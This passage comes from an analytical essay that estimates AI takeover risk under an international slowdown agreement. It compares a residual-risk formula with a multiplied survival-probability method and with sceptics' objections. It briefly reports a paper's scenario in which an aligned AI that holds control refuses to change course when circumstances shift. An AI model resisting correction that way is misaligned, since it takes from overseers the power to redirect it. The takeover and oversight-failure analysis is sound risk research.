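The formula treats misuse and takeover as independent, but this assumption barely changes R when misuse is unlikely. When the agreement may collapse, R is 14.6%. It would be 13.75% if every misuse catastrophe happened in a world that AI would have taken over anyway, and 14.75% if misuse and takeover never happened together.

A more serious problem is that people may estimate b, r₁ and r₂ separately even though one cause affects all three. A government that doubts the danger is more likely to break the agreement, to approve an unsafe system while the agreement holds, and to race carelessly if it collapses.

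Suppose there is an equal chance that governments remain convinced of the danger or come to doubt it.

| Governments' view | b | r₁ | r₂ | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the danger | 5% | 25% | 1% | 2% |
| Doubtful | 45% | 55% | 9% | 30% |

These inputs average 25%, 40% and 5%, the same as when the agreement may collapse. Putting the averages into the formula gives a takeover risk of about 14%, but the two actual risks average about 16%. Nine in ten collapses happen under doubtful governments, so r₁ should be 52%, not 40%.

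The error is only two percentage points, but the average doesn't show the fifteenfold difference between the two kinds of government. Someone judging how safe a slowdown is could learn more from whether leaders still take the danger seriously than from a slightly better estimate of any one input.

Doubt about the danger would also weaken enforcement. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that mutually assured compute destruction is stable only while both governments are strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would be too dangerous. If either government doubted this, it might break the agreement or let the other break it.

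Making an agreement harder to leave would reduce b, but it would also keep doubtful governments involved in deciding which systems are safe. If nobody could leave in the example above, the takeover risk would fall from 16% to 5%, so stronger enforcement is worth having. But the risk would still be slightly higher than the 4% among agreements that would have held anyway, because enforcement doesn't make careless governments more careful.

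The connection could sometimes work the other way. Governments might leave the agreement because alignment research had gone well and the remaining danger really was small. A collapse for that reason would be less dangerous than one caused by a military crisis or by a new president who had never believed in the risk.

### Multiplying the chances that every safeguard fails

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses a different method. It lists four ways humanity could survive AI and multiplies the chances that each one fails.

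In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because the science is too difficult (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity, either because its goals don't lead it to do so (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable any AI that tries (oversight).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, each standing for one way humanity could survive. The tossing stops at the first heads, which means humanity survives. Four tails mean destruction. Each coin's chance of heads is the chance that its way of surviving succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed.

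| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

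Multiplying the chances of failure at each step gives 50% × 50% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%, for the moderate optimist, and 90% × 80% × 50% × 60%, or about 22%, for the person who is hopeful about alignment. People can disagree modestly about each step and still reach very different totals.

Cappelen and colleagues use the method to argue that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, they can keep the total below 5% only by being more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if AI does become powerful. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each make such confidence unreasonable. This usefully challenges people who call the danger speculative, since they also need a believable account of how humanity survives.

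Cappelen and colleagues make two arithmetic errors, neither of which affects the main argument. They say that if each way of surviving has a 5–25% chance of working, the chance of destruction is roughly 24–81%, but the correct range is 32–81%. They also say the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the two estimates of destruction. The optimist's estimate of the chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

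The totals aren't comparable with Greenblatt's 7%. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, so a ban has to last that long to count as a success. They also don't count losing political control as destruction if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Greenblatt could count the same outcome as AI takeover.

The total also depends on which ways to survive are counted. Cappelen and colleagues count four but accept that there may be others. If a fifth had a 20% chance of working after the first four failed, the moderate optimist's total would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

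Correlation could have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Suppose there is an equal chance that each safeguard fails 20% of the time or that each fails 80% of the time. Each safeguard then fails half the time on average, as it does for the moderate optimist, but the chance that all four fail is about 21% instead of 6.25%. The method allows for this, because each estimate assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. But people have to treat those failures as evidence that the later safeguards are more likely to fail too, and a row of identical 50% estimates suggests that they haven't.

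The method also makes it easy to miss the harm a failed slowdown could do. If we leave out the technical plateau and assume that alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working when needed, the chance of destruction without a ban is 25%. A ban with a 50% chance of lasting would cut this to 12.5%. But if a failed ban left a compute overhang that reduced the chances of alignment and oversight working to 30% each, the total would be 24.5%, almost the same as without a ban. The formula with b, r₁ and r₂ is better for judging a slowdown because it treats the risk after a collapse separately.

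Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the chance of destruction under a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than an overall estimate. Residual risk is an estimate for one such strategy, an international slowdown.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it includes a route to catastrophe that someone using the survival method could easily overlook. An aligned AI takes control, circumstances change, and the AI resists changing course. In the paper's example, rapid economic growth causes severe climate change, and the AI won't accept a new plan. So r₂ might be above zero even if developers aligned AI perfectly at handoff. A corrigible AI would reduce this danger.

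*The Economics of p(doom)* begins its calculation with the chance that transformative AI arrives at all. If it doesn't, AI poses no existential risk, but economic growth doesn't speed up much either. The strongest opponents of a slowdown expect roughly this outcome in the near future.

### If superintelligence is not near

Many people reject the AI Futures Project's assumption that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, and experts disagree about more than the date. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One said it was the belief that catastrophe is impossible. Another said current methods wouldn't lead to general AI, and a third was more worried about slow harm to society, such as growing inequality. The published replies are a selection, so they don't show how common each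 view is.

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee found the 2026 scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. He thinks each side finds its own view so intuitive that it struggles to believe the other is serious. His objection concerns how powerful AI could become as well as when. If a very intelligent AI still couldn't overpower humanity, the default risk would be low even if companies built one in 2030.

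The writer Ramez Naam is doubtful for a more technical reason, which is that he thinks AI development has such steeply diminishing returns that an explosion driven by software alone is improbable. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI that might act against people. Thezvi doubts that any evidence would satisfy him, and points out that the takeoff in the scenario doesn't depend on software alone.

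Naam's doubts have some support. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that AI progress is less likely to accelerate towards a mathematical infinity than recent economic models suggest. But it also describes growth that is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, which could still be too fast for governments to handle. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will prevent AI research from compounding, because developers lose more of the benefit to repetition and complexity as they add computing power and AI systems.

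Why the default risk is low matters as much as how low it is. The 40% r₁ in the low-risk case assumes, as in Davidson's example, that a shortage of chips prevents an intelligence explosion. If the obstacle is instead friction that more chips can't overcome, the overhang should do much less harm. If r₁ were 12%, with a 30% chance of collapse and an r₂ of 2%, the slowdown would reduce the takeover risk to 5%, half the default risk. Its opponents would then have to argue that this benefit didn't justify the downsides.

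Naam thinks the restrictions would do great harm and violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He accepts that the proposals aren't meant to be authoritarian, but he considers them profoundly so. He would prefer more safety work, more transparency and outside audits. Thezvi replies that governments already restrict people more severely for worse reasons, and that Naam compares the plan with an unrestrained race in which nothing goes seriously wrong. That comparison is unfair if superintelligence is near, but fairly reasonable if it isn't.

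Thezvi concedes that adopting Plan A, or something equally disruptive, would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. One of his readers disagrees, arguing that a pause might also give governments time to prevent mass cyberattacks by less capable AI. That could justify a short delay in releasing certain models, but hardly ten years of controls on chips and research.

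Vitalik Buterin thinks the two sides have incompatible views of the world. The plan's supporters expect superintelligence by 2040 unless governments make an enormous effort to stop it. Its opponents call them naive about politics, but don't seem to think it naive to assume that superintelligence would go well. Buterin says the opponents' position makes complete sense if AI remains a normal technology but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030 and almost certain by 2040, and he doesn't know which is the case.

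Someone in Naam's position can support the plan without thinking that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Suppose the plan would lower the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 15% if superintelligence were near, and would only do harm if it weren't. If that harm were as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe, the plan would be worthwhile for anyone who put the chance that superintelligence was near above one in eight. If it were as bad as a 35% chance of catastrophe, the threshold would be one in two. Naam might put the harm closer to the 35% figure, since a permanent loss of political freedom could itself be a catastrophe.

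Buterin suggests that sceptics and worried people agree in advance on events that would make a slowdown more acceptable, such as an extremely severe pandemic, unemployment above 25% or an incident with autonomous killer drones. Sceptics could agree because they don't expect these events, and worried people because they do. Thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep such a promise, since people have already carried on despite several warning signs they once considered obvious.

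Some of these triggers could also come too late. AI might automate AI research before it put a quarter of workers out of a job, and an agreement would then have to stop an intelligence explosion already under way. A trigger based on how much AI research runs without human direction would give governments more warning. Tracking that measure would also test for the feedback loop that Naam considers improbable.
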